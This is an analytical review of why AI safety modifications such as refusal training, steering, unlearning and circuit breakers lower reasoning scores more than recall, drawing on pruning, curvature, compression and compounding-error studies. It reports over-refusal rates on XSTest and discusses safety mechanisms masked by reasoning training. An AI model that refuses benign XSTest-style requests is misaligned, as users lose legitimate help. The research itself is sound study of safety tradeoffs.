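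Refusal rates also vary with the training setup. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that a STAR-1 version of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B refused 36.4% of XSTest, close to the 34.8% in *Beyond Safe Answers*. *ThinkSafe* reports only 2.4% for its version, which was trained with a small adapter. That version's harmful answers to WildJailbreak prompts fell only from 53.2% to 48.8%, so its low refusal rate may mean that the training had little effect.

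### Wrong answers in ordinary-looking traces

Some losses don't fit any of the four behaviors. Steering lowered Phi-3 Mini's GSM8K score even though the model refused none of the benchmark questions, and its wrong answer to the apartment problem was readable.

Results from SafeChain also fit poorly with the idea that models merely stop thinking. Jeung and colleagues report that models trained on it took about as long to answer as the originals, but the 8B model solved 21 fewer MATH-500 problems and five fewer AIME problems. Chance could explain either drop on its own, but because thinking time was similar and refusals were few, worse reasoning is a plausible cause.

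*Safety Tax* gives an example of what this can look like, although it concerns vocabulary more than logic. The researchers asked s1.1-32B for a Spanish swear word beginning with f. Before SafeChain training, the model found one after a long search through its memory. After training, it searched in much the same way but did not find the word.

Distinguishing such errors from changed habits requires reading the traces. *Beyond Safe Answers* used GPT-4o to grade MATH-500 traces from before and after the paper's own safety training, which uses a small adapter and rewards safe traces and safe answers separately. Average length fell only slightly, from 3,664 to 3,594 tokens. The share of traces with every step correct rose from 59.8% to 69.0%, and the share whose final answer followed from the trace rose from 52.8% to 66.4%.

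That is good evidence that the training did not damage this model, provided GPT-4o can check competition mathematics reliably. The improvement is harder to interpret. The original model's low score suggests that the test did not capture its full ability, and the training may have made its output more orderly without making it better at mathematics. Applying the same grading to DirectRefusal or a steered model would be more informative, because those modifications clearly lowered scores.

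### Can the score be recovered?

If a small change lets a modified model again solve problems it could solve before the modification, the ability was probably still there. There seems to be no published test like this on reasoning lost to safety training, but related work suggests how to run one and how its results could be misleading.

The easiest change to the prompt is to begin the answer for the model, as the standard programming tests do. If the model then succeeds, that is convincing evidence that it can still reason, as long as the prompt supplies none of the solution.

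If the modified model's reasoning traces have become shorter, the evaluator can use budget forcing, which prevents the model from ending its thinking until it has written a set number of tokens. If the score recovers, that is strong evidence that the model had only stopped thinking. If it doesn't, that is only weak evidence of lost ability, because forcing can hurt an undamaged model. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that forcing made little difference to a 14B DeepSeek model and could lower the accuracy of a 70B one. In *The Markovian Thinker*, forcing raised the 1.5B model's average thinking from 17,000 to 25,000 tokens, and AIME accuracy fell steadily, apparently because the extra text overwrote useful partial work. The evaluator therefore needs to apply the same forcing to the original model as a control.

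Drawing many answers to each problem helps if the ability is intact but rarely appears. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each try solves it at least once in k tries with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model has a probability p = 0.1 of solving a problem on each independent try, it has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in 32 tries. Repeated sampling is useless on four-option questions, where random guessing succeeds at least once in eight tries 90% of the time. It also can't distinguish a hidden ability from a weakened one, since hiding or weakening an ability can lower p.

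Brief retraining is the most powerful test and the easiest to misread. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) taught a model one task and then another, and accuracy on the first fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps. The researchers then retrained the model for one pass on half of the first task's data, which restored its performance on the other half. The retraining data didn't include the facts in that other half, so the model could only answer correctly if it still had them.

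That logic works for separate facts but less well for reasoning, because practice on some mathematics problems can improve performance on others. Training a chat model on just a thousand worked examples produced s1.1-32B and raised the MATH-500 score by 26 points. If a damaged model recovered after the same training, it might have relearned the skill rather than regained access to it. A fairer test would give the chat model and the damaged model the same small amount of practice and see whether the damaged one improves much faster.

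Recovery without any practice on the old material is better evidence. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a small transformer on invented biographies and then on new ones only. When all the new answers came from one part of the vocabulary, recall of old facts with answers elsewhere collapsed, then partly returned as training on the new facts continued. In a simplified model of the process, the activations h for an old fact initially change at the rate

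dh/dt ≈ −α δ̄,

where α measures how much the questions have in common and δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts. Nothing on the right depends on which old fact it is, so all of them shift together. The shift hides the old answers but keeps the differences between them, and subtracting it removed the collapse in the transformer.

DirectRefusal looks like a good candidate for such a shift, since all its traces are the same sentence. This is speculation, because Palit and colleagues studied factual recall, not reasoning or safety training. Their result does show that a model can also fail to recall facts it still holds, so a low score on a knowledge test is no better proof of erasure than a low score in mathematics.

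Editing the weights can also restore a score. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) filters out the part of a fine-tuning update that looks like random noise, which moves damaged abilities back toward their original level without retraining. This doesn't prove that the damaged model still had those abilities. Removing the entire update would restore them by definition, so removing part of it shows only that the harmful part can be separated from the useful part.

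A model can also have some ability that is hidden and some that is lost. In the biography experiments, recall of the old facts recovered only partly, then declined slowly and permanently. Small changes specific to each fact had been building up alongside the shared shift. Similarly, a reasoning model could regain most of its score once it starts thinking again but still make more mistakes than before.

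## Do refusal, recall and reasoning share the same internal parts?

Changed habits explain much of the damage in models that skip their thinking, but they don't explain wrong steps in traces that otherwise look normal. One possible cause of those errors is shared circuitry, meaning that some of the neurons or directions that produce a refusal also take part in reasoning, so safety training that alters them disturbs reasoning too. But refusal might overlap just as much with recall, so shared circuitry can explain the greater damage to reasoning only if the parts that matter for refusal matter more for reasoning than for recall.

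A direct test would be to find the parts a model needs for refusal, disable them, and compare how much performance drops on free-answer trivia and on math problems solved step by step. No published study seems to do exactly this, but several come close.

### How to look for shared parts

The most direct tool is ablation, switching off part of the model to see what it can no longer do. Researchers set the part's output to zero, replace it with its average over many inputs, or swap in its output from an unrelated input.

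Researchers can also compare two behaviors by contrasting prompts to find a direction for each, as they do for steering. If the two directions have a high cosine similarity, the model represents the behaviors similarly. The contrasted prompts have to match closely in other respects, or the directions will also reflect differences in topic and wording.

Researchers can also score every neuron's importance to each of two tasks and count the neurons that rank high for both. Some would overlap by chance: if 40% of neurons rank high for one task and 30% for the other, two random sets of those sizes would share about 12% of all neurons. Neurons that handle grammar probably rank high for every task, so an overlap between refusal and reasoning is weak evidence of a specific link between them unless refusal overlaps less with recall.

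### Pruning the reasoning neurons

Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, ran the test in reverse. They disabled parts that matter for reasoning and measured safety. In two R1-Distill models, they scored importance by

S = |W| · ‖X‖₂,

the size of a weight times the size of the inputs that reach it. They took the top 40% on worked reasoning problems and removed from that list anything in the top 30% on safety examples. Pruning what remained made both models clearly safer, while pruning a random 20% left their safety unchanged.

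If refusal used the same parts as reasoning, this pruning should have weakened refusal. Li, Si and colleagues conclude that reasoning training left the original safety mechanism in place but masked it, because harmful prompts now trigger long reasoning instead of a refusal.

However, their selection excluded the shared neurons before the test began, so the result can't rule out shared neurons. It shows only that refusal can work without a good part of what reasoning uses. The random control is also weak, because the pruned set could hold anywhere from 10% to 40% of the neurons, and high-scoring neurons affect the output more than random ones. A badly damaged model may also give fewer harmful answers because it writes less usable text. Pruning neurons that score high for trivia would have been a useful comparison.

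In a simpler experiment from the same study, the researchers added safety text to the prompt in three published ways, without pruning or otherwise changing the weights. JailbreakBench in the table is a set of harmful requests.

| Model | Safety text | Harmful answers on JailbreakBench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 8B | None | 33% | 88% |
| | ICD | 17% | 77% |
| | PAT | 19% | 81% |
| | Self-Remind | 27% | 75% |
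| R1-Distill 7B | None | 45% | 92% |
| | ICD | 23% | 81% |
| | PAT | 29% | 87% |
| | Self-Remind | 34% | 83% |

GSM8K scores fell by 5 to 13 points even though the network was undamaged. Larger losses did not come with larger safety gains, which weakens the case that the drop came from competition between refusal and reasoning. In the 8B model, Self-Remind lowered GSM8K scores the most and reduced harmful answers the least. The extra text in the prompt may have distracted the models, and a neutral instruction of the same length would have tested that. The experiment did not test recall.

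Li, Si and colleagues then trained small adapters that make a model's activations on harmful prompts resemble those of the pruned model, using worked mathematics problems from LIMO as the retain set. They report that four reasoning models became much safer without losing reasoning performance. That should have been difficult if refusal and reasoning shared many of the same internal parts.

### Refusal lies close to "I don't know"

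*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* found that useful and harmful prompts activate overlapping regions. But useful prompts include both requests for facts and problems to solve, so this kind of overlap gives no reason to expect more damage to reasoning than to recall.

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) found an overlap between refusal and recall. They studied two reasons a model may decline a request: it lacks a fact, or the request is unsafe. They built 213 groups of four prompts on matching topics. Each group has a prompt about something invented, a prompt about something real but sensitive, and a nearly identical version of each that the model should answer. Subtracting the model's activations on the answerable version from those on the original prompt gives one direction for each kind of refusal.

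At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79 in six models. Unrelated directions would have a cosine near zero. The researchers also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto the line midway between them. These values follow from the cosines, because the projection for unit directions with cosine c is always √((1 + c)/2), so they add no further evidence.

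Shared wording doesn't explain the match, since the refused prompts had less similar activations than the answerable ones. The overlap was also asymmetric. A classifier trained on safety refusals recognized knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals recognized safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

This counts against the shared-circuitry explanation of the asymmetry. If safety training strengthens a general tendency to decline, it should make a model more likely to say "I don't know" to factual questions. There is no obvious reason for algebra to suffer more. MMLU's usual scoring would not detect this damage to recall.

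This supports only a limited conclusion, because a mechanism for declining is not the mechanism that retrieves facts. Son and colleagues also didn't look for a reasoning direction, so we can't tell from their results whether refusal lies closer to recall or to reasoning.

### Removing the reasoning component from a steering vector

The multimodal unlearning study by Li, Yao and colleagues did look for one. They had a model answer each question twice, once step by step and once in a single sentence, and subtracted the activations. The main directions among these differences form what they call the reasoning retain subspace. If P is the projection onto that subspace and v is the unlearning direction, the steering changes the activations h by

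(I − P)v(v·h).

The factor (I − P) removes the part of the push that lies in the reasoning subspace. With this factor, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B could still reason about people it was supposed to remember, but the share of valid reasoning dropped noticeably when the factor was left out.

This is weaker evidence than it first appears that steering damages reasoning through an identifiable set of directions. The unprotected version also lacked a gate, a rule that leaves a question unsteered if its activations lie mostly in the reasoning subspace. The model was therefore steered on every question, and either change could have caused the damage. The gate is also hard to understand from the paper. Under the stated rule, a higher threshold means more steering, yet Li, Yao and colleagues report that the highest thresholds blocked most of it.

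The protection wasn't specific to reasoning either. In the earlier figures, accuracy on short factual questions about the same people also collapsed without it. Isolating the reasoning component would require keeping the gate in place and comparing the removal of the reasoning subspace with the removal of a random subspace of the same size.

### Curvature

Even a clear loss of reasoning after safety training would need to be compared with the effects of changes unrelated to safety. If any disturbance damages mathematics most, the loss isn't evidence about refusal in particular. The curvature experiment by Merullo and colleagues is a useful comparison because it had no connection with safety.

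A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. If the weights of a trained model move by a small amount δ, the loss changes by roughly

½ δᵀHδ,

where the matrix H describes the curvature. Along a sharply curved direction, a small move raises the loss a lot. Along a flat one, it makes hardly any difference.

A memorized passage depends on precise weights, so the loss on that passage curves very sharply in some weight directions. These directions differ from passage to passage, so they look flat when the loss is averaged over a lot of text. Suppose there are 1,000 examples. A mechanism they all use might have a curvature of 1 on each, which averages to 1. A direction that only one memorized passage uses might have a curvature of 100 on that passage and 0 on the rest, which averages to 0.1.

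Merullo and colleagues used about 20 million tokens to estimate the average curvature of the loss in three late layers of OLMo-2 7B. They split each weight matrix into pieces uᵢvⱼᵀ, where vⱼ is an input direction and uᵢ is an output direction. The curvature of each piece is λᵢμⱼ, where μⱼ measures how strong the inputs are along vⱼ and λᵢ measures how sensitive the loss is to outputs along uᵢ. They kept the pieces with the highest curvature, up to 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. Exact recitation of memorized text fell from 99.9% to 3.4%.

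The edited model kept nearly all of its logical reasoning and open-book performance, lost some closed-book recall and lost the most in mathematics. The table shows the results for individual tests and includes BalancedSubnet, an existing unlearning method that switches off selected weights to make memorized text unlikely while protecting other text. The shares are corrected for guessing.

| Test | Original | Curvature edit | Share kept | BalancedSubnet | Share kept |
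|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% | 76.6% | 98% |
| PopQA | 80.7% | 59.8% | 74% | 77.9% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% | 61.0% | 90% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 40% | 27.2% | 93% |
| Counting objects | 62.4% | 39.6% | 63% | 45.6% | 73% |
| Working out who is lying | 82.4% | 82.8% | 101% | 82.0% | 99% |
| Ordering three objects from clues | 56.4% | 60.8% | 119% | 56.8% | 102% |

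The curvature edit damaged both recall and arithmetic but did not hurt performance on these two logic tests. In the GSM8K example mentioned earlier, the edited model failed only at the final addition, though Merullo and colleagues note that some of its other answers differed more from the original model's. They suggest that the model either memorizes arithmetic problems or relies on narrow directions for exact calculation.

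The evidence that logic is robust to the edit is weaker than the overall result implies. In one example, the edited model correctly answers a true-or-false expression that the original got wrong. But both models wrongly evaluate "False or not (True)" as true, and the edited one reaches the right answer only because it then joins the two halves with "and" instead of "or". On a test of tracking three shuffled objects, the model scored 34.8% before the edit and 37.2% after it. Guessing gives 33%, so the original model had almost no ability to lose on this test.

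BalancedSubnet's results were much closer to the claimed asymmetry. The TriviaQA score hardly changed, but the edited model solved about 86 fewer of the 1,319 GSM8K problems. There are two reasons for caution. The edited model sometimes got stuck repeating the word "measure", which would harm a written solution more than a short answer. And on a third recall test, which covers factual relations such as the capital of a country, the paper reports 0.268 for the edited model and 74.855% for the original. Unless 0.268 is a misprint, recall fell sharply on this test, whether the figure means 0.3% or 26.8%.

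Safety training could harm arithmetic even if arithmetic shares no parts with refusal, because of how the loss curves. A retain loss is an average over ordinary text, so it strongly resists weight changes along curved directions but lets the weights drift along flat ones. Exact calculation and rare facts both seem to use flat directions. After the curvature edit, accuracy on a common relation such as a country's largest city barely changed, while accuracy on company chief executives fell by 78% of its original value. If safety modifications work this way, rare facts should disappear along with arithmetic, though nobody seems to have checked, and a recall test full of common facts would miss the loss.

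### Pruning, quantization and noise

Developers often compress models to make them cheaper to run. Pruning sets some weights to zero, and quantization stores the weights with fewer bits. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) compared two pruning methods and one quantization method with four kinds of random damage, including added noise and missing layers. They tested eight chat models on 16 short-answer tasks and corrected every score for guessing.

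They describe the share of a task's score that survives as

c = exp(−nh),

where h is the strength of the damage and n the fragility of the task. If one task keeps 80% of its score, a task twice as fragile keeps 0.8², or 64%. The damage sets the pace, and the fragilities set the order in which tasks fail.

Tasks failed in much the same order under different kinds of damage. Within a model, task fragility under one instance of random damage had a median correlation of 0.90 with fragility under another, and 0.875 with fragility under compression. Tasks failed early when the intact model scored the right answer only slightly higher than the best wrong one.

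In this experiment, some recall tasks failed earlier than others, and so did some calculations. Recall of well-known countries' capitals was among the last abilities to fail, while MMLU's knowledge questions were more fragile than the average task. Among facts the intact model knew, those with rare answers failed first. Sums became more fragile with each extra number, in all 20 measurable combinations of model and damage.

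The answer format also affected fragility. Under random damage, writing a short answer was 1.5 times as fragile as choosing it from a list, and writing it twice in a fixed format was about eight times as fragile. Most errors in the fixed format contained the right answer but broke the format. A study that tests recall with multiple-choice questions and reasoning with written answers will therefore tend to find reasoning more fragile, even if the damage affects both abilities equally.

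This helps explain why earlier compression studies disagree. Wang and Bagci cite Jaiswal and colleagues (2024), who found that pruning damaged closed-book recall before the ability to use information in the prompt, and *UniComp* (2026), which found that knowledge survived while reasoning and instruction following declined. Wang and Bagci could recompute 13 published rankings of what fails first. In nine, the difference shrank, vanished or reversed when they corrected for guessing or compared tasks within one answer format. In one study of longer prompts, Mistral-7B lost 34 points on GSM8K and 20 on MMLU, but after correction the losses were 48% of its GSM8K score and 70% of its MMLU score.

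In a few cases, reasoning did fail before recall. When Gromov and colleagues (2025) removed a fifth of a model's layers, its GSM8K score fell from 50.0% to 10.6%, while its MMLU score held steady. The MMLU score held steady even when the model wrote out its reasoning before choosing an answer, so the need to write a long answer can't fully explain the drop on GSM8K.

The shared order doesn't extend to long written reasoning. Wang and Bagci tested four models under noise and under pruning, on programming, instruction following, function calling and GSM8K with written steps. They had predicted that at least 12 of the 16 combinations of task and model would keep roughly the same place in the order, but only 10 did. GSM8K became more fragile under pruning than under noise in three of the four models, so whether multi-step reasoning fails early depends on the kind of damage.

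### Recalling two facts and joining them

Combining facts is the simplest kind of multi-step reasoning, and a model can fail at it while knowing every fact involved. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) shows that this ability is unreliable even in undamaged models. Three small models answered 19 or 20 of 20 single questions correctly, but only 11 or 12 of 20 questions that required combining those answers. Asked for the capital of Hamlet's country, for example, a model might stop at "Denmark".

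According to research summarized in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), a transformer answers such a question by working out the linking fact (Denmark) in its lower layers and using it to retrieve the answer in its upper layers. Damage to the connection between these layers could make the model fail the question without erasing either fact.

Niu (2026), in *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, trained small models from scratch on invented facts. Ordinary transformers memorized the facts but did little better than guessing on new two-step questions. Models did far better if they ran the same layers several times or could read from a shared memory at several points in the computation. The memory consisted of small networks called experts. In one design, Niu traced each fact to a dominant expert, and the model used the same expert whether the question asked for the fact alone or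 needed it as the second step of a chain.

Niu then edited single facts and checked whether the two-step answers that depended on them changed to match. The test counted only edits that changed the model's direct answer, and only two-step questions the model had answered correctly before the edit. In models with the memory, 71% to 96% of the two-step answers changed to match, depending on the training run. In ordinary transformers, at most 3% did. Whether recall and composition share the same parts therefore depends on how the model is built. In an ordinary transformer, recalling a fact and using it in a chain seem to depend on partly different parts, so damage could affect one without the other.

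The model in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) had a shared channel for broadcasting information that served composition almost exclusively. Across eight runs, switching the channel off reduced the number of correct answers to composition questions by 205 to 293 out of 512. Setting the broadcast to zero or to its average changed the number of correct answers to local questions by no more than 17 in either direction. But substituting a broadcast from an unrelated case reduced that number by up to 76, so even in this model, how separate the abilities look depends on the choice of ablation.

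Both experiments used models built for the purpose. But switching off a broadcast channel has nothing to do with refusal, and it still reduced performance on composition far more than on local questions. So if safety training damages multi-step reasoning more than recall, that is only weak evidence that refusal and reasoning share circuitry.

### Is the damage from safety modifications different?

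The term "reasoning" loosely covers calculation, logic, joining facts and sustaining a long solution, each of which can fail separately. The curvature edit left OLMo-2 with 66% of its GSM8K score and 95% of its raw average on BBH, a collection of difficult tasks. In the *GUARD* study of unlearning, gradient ascent on harmful requests had roughly the opposite effect, leaving 87% of the MATH-500 score but only 42% of the BBH score. Although the models and test settings differed, the two edits damaged different parts of reasoning.

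The next table compares quantization to three bits per weight with some of the safety modifications already discussed. Wang and Bagci recalculated the quantization losses from an earlier study. The shares are corrected for guessing.

| Change | Model | MMLU kept | GSM8K kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 7B | 62% | 58% |
| Quantization | 13B | 83% | 66% |
| Quantization | 70B | 90% | 86% |
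| Refusal training | Llama-3-8B | 100% | 93% |
| Latent adversarial training | Llama-3-8B | 95% | 80% |
| Circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B | 99% | 100% |
| Refusal steering at 2.0 | Llama-3.1-8B | 89% | 97% |
| Refusal steering at 3.0 | Llama-3.1-8B | 65% | 9% |

Quantization lowered GSM8K scores by a larger proportion than MMLU scores in all three models, so this gap is not unique to safety training. Latent adversarial training produced a gap about as wide as the one in the quantized 13B model, but lowered MMLU scores much less. Circuit breakers produced no gap. These results don't seem to show a pattern specific to safety training, although the comparison is rough because the models and test settings differ.

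Steering is the exception to the formula exp(−nh), under which the logarithms of the GSM8K and MMLU shares should stay in a fixed ratio however strong the damage becomes. For Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio of GSM8K to MMLU is about 0.3 at a steering strength of 2.0, 1.1 at 2.5 and 5.7 at 3.0. Mathematics therefore went from being much less fragile than recall to much more fragile, which can't happen under the formula if both abilities share the same h.

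Either refusal steering differs from ordinary damage, or any strong enough disturbance makes long written solutions break down suddenly. The second possibility fits Wang and Bagci's finding that long tasks don't follow the shared order. Researchers could test which is right by steering the same model along random directions until its MMLU score fell as much as it did under refusal steering, then checking whether GSM8K also collapsed.

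## Do small errors grow over a long computation?

A model has more chances to make a mistake in a long solution than in a short answer. A modification that makes each step slightly less reliable could therefore ruin many long solutions while barely affecting answers to one-step questions, even if refusal and reasoning share no mechanisms inside the model.

In the simplest model, a problem takes n steps, each step independently succeeds with probability p, and one wrong step makes the answer wrong. The solution is then correct with probability pⁿ. If a safety modification lowers p from 0.99 to 0.98, accuracy falls by one percentage point on one-step questions but by 24 points on 50-step problems, from 60.5% to 36.4%.

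The same calculation applies to recall. If a model gets each capital city right 99% of the time, it will list 50 of them without a mistake 60.5% of the time. At 98% accuracy, that falls to 36.4%. Recall may look more robust than reasoning partly because questions on recall tests usually require only one fact each.

The fraction of the original score that remains is (p′/p)ⁿ, where p′ is the new value of p. This equals exp(−nh) with h = ln(p/p′), the formula Wang and Bagci used for compressed models, with the number of steps in place of a task's fragility. Doubling a small error rate roughly squares the chance of success. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same assumptions to show that a model can finish a task of about ln(s)/ln(p) steps with probability s. For a 50% chance of success, that is 69 steps when p is 0.99 and 35 when it is 0.98.

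### How much of the damage could this explain?

Latent adversarial training left Llama-3-8B with 95% of its MMLU score and 80% of its GSM8K score, one of the clearest cases of the asymmetry. If an MMLU question counts as one step, a GSM8K problem would need about 4.5 equally fragile steps for the GSM8K score to fall that far. GSM8K problems typically take two to eight steps, so compounding errors alone could produce the gap.

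Errors that accumulate over steps could also explain why refusal training lowered the same model's GSM8K score but left its MMLU score flat. If a problem takes eight steps, keeping 93% of the GSM8K score means losing about 0.9% per step. A loss of that size would lower the MMLU score by less than half a point, too little to notice.

The formula fits only loosely, because looking up a fact and adding two numbers may not be equally fragile. It also can't explain cases where recall is damaged more than reasoning. RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations, removed a quarter of the 8B R1-Distill model's above-chance MMLU score but didn't lower its MATH-500 score. Compounding errors never make a long problem less affected than a single step, so either the two tests depend on different abilities or MMLU was measuring something besides knowledge.

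### When steps are not independent

The reliability of each step doesn't determine the reliability of the whole computation. *Odds Law* (2026) gives limits that hold however the errors are related. With 50 steps at 99% each, the whole computation could succeed anywhere from 50% to 99% of the time. At 98% each, the range is 0% to 98%. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) explains that the overall success rate is higher than the product of the steps' success rates when errors cluster on the same hard cases, and lower when errors are spread out or arise in the handoff between steps.

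*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models chains of 20 tasks on simulated software services. Multiplying the success rates for the separate tasks gives an expected success rate of about 41% for the chains, but 74% succeeded. The grading weakens this as evidence against compounding, because it covered only the final result and the earlier steps that mattered for it. Successful runs made a median of 14 calls to the services for 20 nominal tasks, so some of the tasks probably couldn't cause a failure. Of the failed runs, 77% had done the work correctly but reported the result wrongly.

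The opposite happened in mathematics. *R-Horizon* (2025) links existing problems into chains by replacing a number in each one with a value that depends on the previous answer. A model gets credit only if it solves every problem in the chain. Each prediction below is the accuracy on single problems raised to the power of the chain length.

| Model | Source of problems | Single problems | Chain length | Predicted | Measured |
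|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 93.6% | 8 | 59% | 11.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 93.6% | 16 | 35% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2025 | 87.3% | 5 | 51% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | AIME 2024 | 93.7% | 5 | 72% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | AIME 2025 | 92.3% | 5 | 67% | 29.2% |

The formula works well for Qwen3-235B-Thinking on AIME 2024 and badly everywhere else. Models often stopped early and answered only some of the problems. When they checked their work, they mostly checked the current problem, so mistakes in earlier ones went uncorrected. Errors in passing a value from one problem to the next were fairly rare.

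A model's ability to solve long chains of problems can also change while its accuracy on single problems barely changes. Reinforcement learning on single problems raised the 7B model's MATH-500 score from 93.6% to 95.6%, but its score on chains of eight fell from 11.8% to 8.4%. Training on chains of four instead produced scores of 94.6% on single problems and 50.6% on chains of eight. A safety modification could plausibly damage only performance on chains, which ordinary benchmarks wouldn't show.

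### Errors that lead to more errors

A model could fail on a long task because it loses the plan, lacks a fact or carries out a step badly. Sinha and colleagues isolated the third cause. They gave models a dictionary of common words, each with a number. On each turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The plan and the facts were in the prompt, and the models answered without writing out their reasoning.

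All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn wouldn't reach that point until turn 69. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, even though a turn counted as correct if the model added properly to a wrong total. *LEAD* (2026) also describes accuracy dropping quickly on long puzzles where the plan is trivial or supplied.

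To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The models did worse at turn 100 when the history contained more errors. Very large models performed almost perfectly with a long, correct history, but they still got worse when it contained mistakes. If this happens inside a written solution, a small rise in the error rate would do more harm than pⁿ implies, because each mistake would make the next one more likely.

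Earlier mistakes may not make reasoning models less accurate. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were just as accurate at turn 100 when their entire history was wrong. But they reasoned afresh on each turn and didn't refer back to their earlier answers. In a derivation thousands of tokens long, each line depends on the lines above it, so the experiment doesn't show whether a reasoning model recovers from a mistake in the middle of its own trace.

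### Errors that don't matter

The case for compounding gets much weaker if n counts tokens. At 99% accuracy per token, only 37% of 100-token texts would be free of errors, and language models plainly do better than that. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that most tokens follow from grammar and the nearby text, so a slip in them is rare or harmless. If k tokens are critical and the other n − k are not, they propose

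P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where e_key and e_non are the two error rates. They expect k to grow more slowly than n, and perhaps to stop growing, in which case long texts would be nearly as reliable as short ones.

Arbuzov and colleagues assembled this argument from other people's results and did not fit it to data. It is persuasive for essays, where a badly chosen synonym changes nothing. In a worked calculation, though, every intermediate result feeds into the answer, so the number of critical tokens should grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps, and counting steps already leaves out most of the harmless tokens.

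### Catching mistakes

Models also correct some of their own errors, which changes the numbers a lot. If a model corrects a share c of its errors, the error rate per step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − c). This table gives the chance of completing 50 steps correctly.

| Errors made per step | None caught | 50% caught | 80% caught | 90% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60.5% | 77.8% | 90.5% | 95.1% |
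| 2% | 36.4% | 60.5% | 81.8% | 90.5% |

If checking catches 90% of errors, doubling the error rate lowers the score from 95.1% to 90.5%. The drop is under 5 points, instead of 24 without checking, so good checking could hide most of the damage a modification does.

But a modification might weaken the model's ability to catch its own errors. If the model still makes errors in 1% of steps but catches 80% of them instead of 90%, twice as many go uncaught, which has the same effect as doubling its error rate. If it catches only half, its accuracy falls by 17 points. This damage wouldn't show up on a one-step recall question, because the model has no chance to look back. Any safety training that shortens the reasoning trace could cause it.

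The best evidence on weakened checking comes from *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026), which describes a method meant to save computing time. The method adds a steering direction at paragraph breaks in the trace, making Qwen3 models continue where they would otherwise express doubt. On MATH-500, it removed 89% of the paragraphs that open by expressing doubt, usually with a word like "Wait". The smallest model's accuracy fell by about three points overall, with losses of 0.0, 0.8, 1.0, 2.0 and 8.2 points from the easiest of the five difficulty levels to the hardest. Random directions of the same size did no measurable harm. On 128 competition problems, four models with between 1.7 and 235 billion weights lost between 3 and 7 points.

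We'd expect this if hard problems rely on checks. But Vitenko notes that the experiment doesn't separate lost checks from other effects of steering. At full strength, for example, the smallest model switched into Chinese in 37% of its competition answers. Vitenko also trained a classifier to recognize when a useful check was coming and turned the steering off at those points. This preserved no more accuracy than turning it off at random. It should have preserved more if the missing checks were the problem and the classifier worked well enough.

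Most checks don't change whether the model's answer is right. Vitenko stopped the model before and after 43,539 episodes of doubt and made it give its current answer each time. The answer went from wrong to right in only 1.8% of the episodes, and from right to wrong in 1.2%. With about 44 episodes per trace, that is roughly three corrections for every four traces and one new mistake for every two, though some of the corrections may just be the model getting further through the problem. Steering the model toward more doubt nearly doubled the number of doubting paragraphs without improving accuracy. So the number of times "Wait" appears in a trace is a poor measure of how many errors the model catches.

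### Steering at every token

Refusal steering gives a reason to suspect that more than the ordinary compounding of errors is involved. When O'Brien and colleagues raised the steering strength from 2.0 to 3.0 in Llama-3.1-8B, the model's GSM8K score collapsed. The table converts those scores into a loss per step, assuming eight steps per problem.

| Steering strength | MMLU lost, corrected for guessing | GSM8K lost | GSM8K lost per step |
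|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 11% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 2.5 | 21% | 23% | 3% |
| 3.0 | 35% | 91% | 26% |

Compounding helps explain the loss at a strength of 3.0, because almost every eight-step solution will fail if each step fails a quarter of the time. It doesn't explain why the loss per step rises about eightfold with each increase in strength while the MMLU loss less than doubles.

The effects of steering may compound as the model writes. For every token it processes, a transformer stores two lists of numbers per layer, called keys and values, which its attention layers use to produce later tokens. Steering at one layer changes the keys and values stored for that token in all the layers above. The next token is computed from these altered values and is then steered as well. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) describes how small changes can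 add up in this way across layers and tokens and lead to "oversteering". The altered words also stay in the text and influence everything that follows. When the answer is a single letter, these effects have almost no time to build up.

Two studies report results consistent with small errors growing over a long computation. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) finds that constant steering can make a model repeat a word over and over, and proposes weakening the steering as a multi-step solution proceeds. In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), models wrote long texts by repeatedly continuing their own output, and constant steering produced the largest rise in incoherent language.

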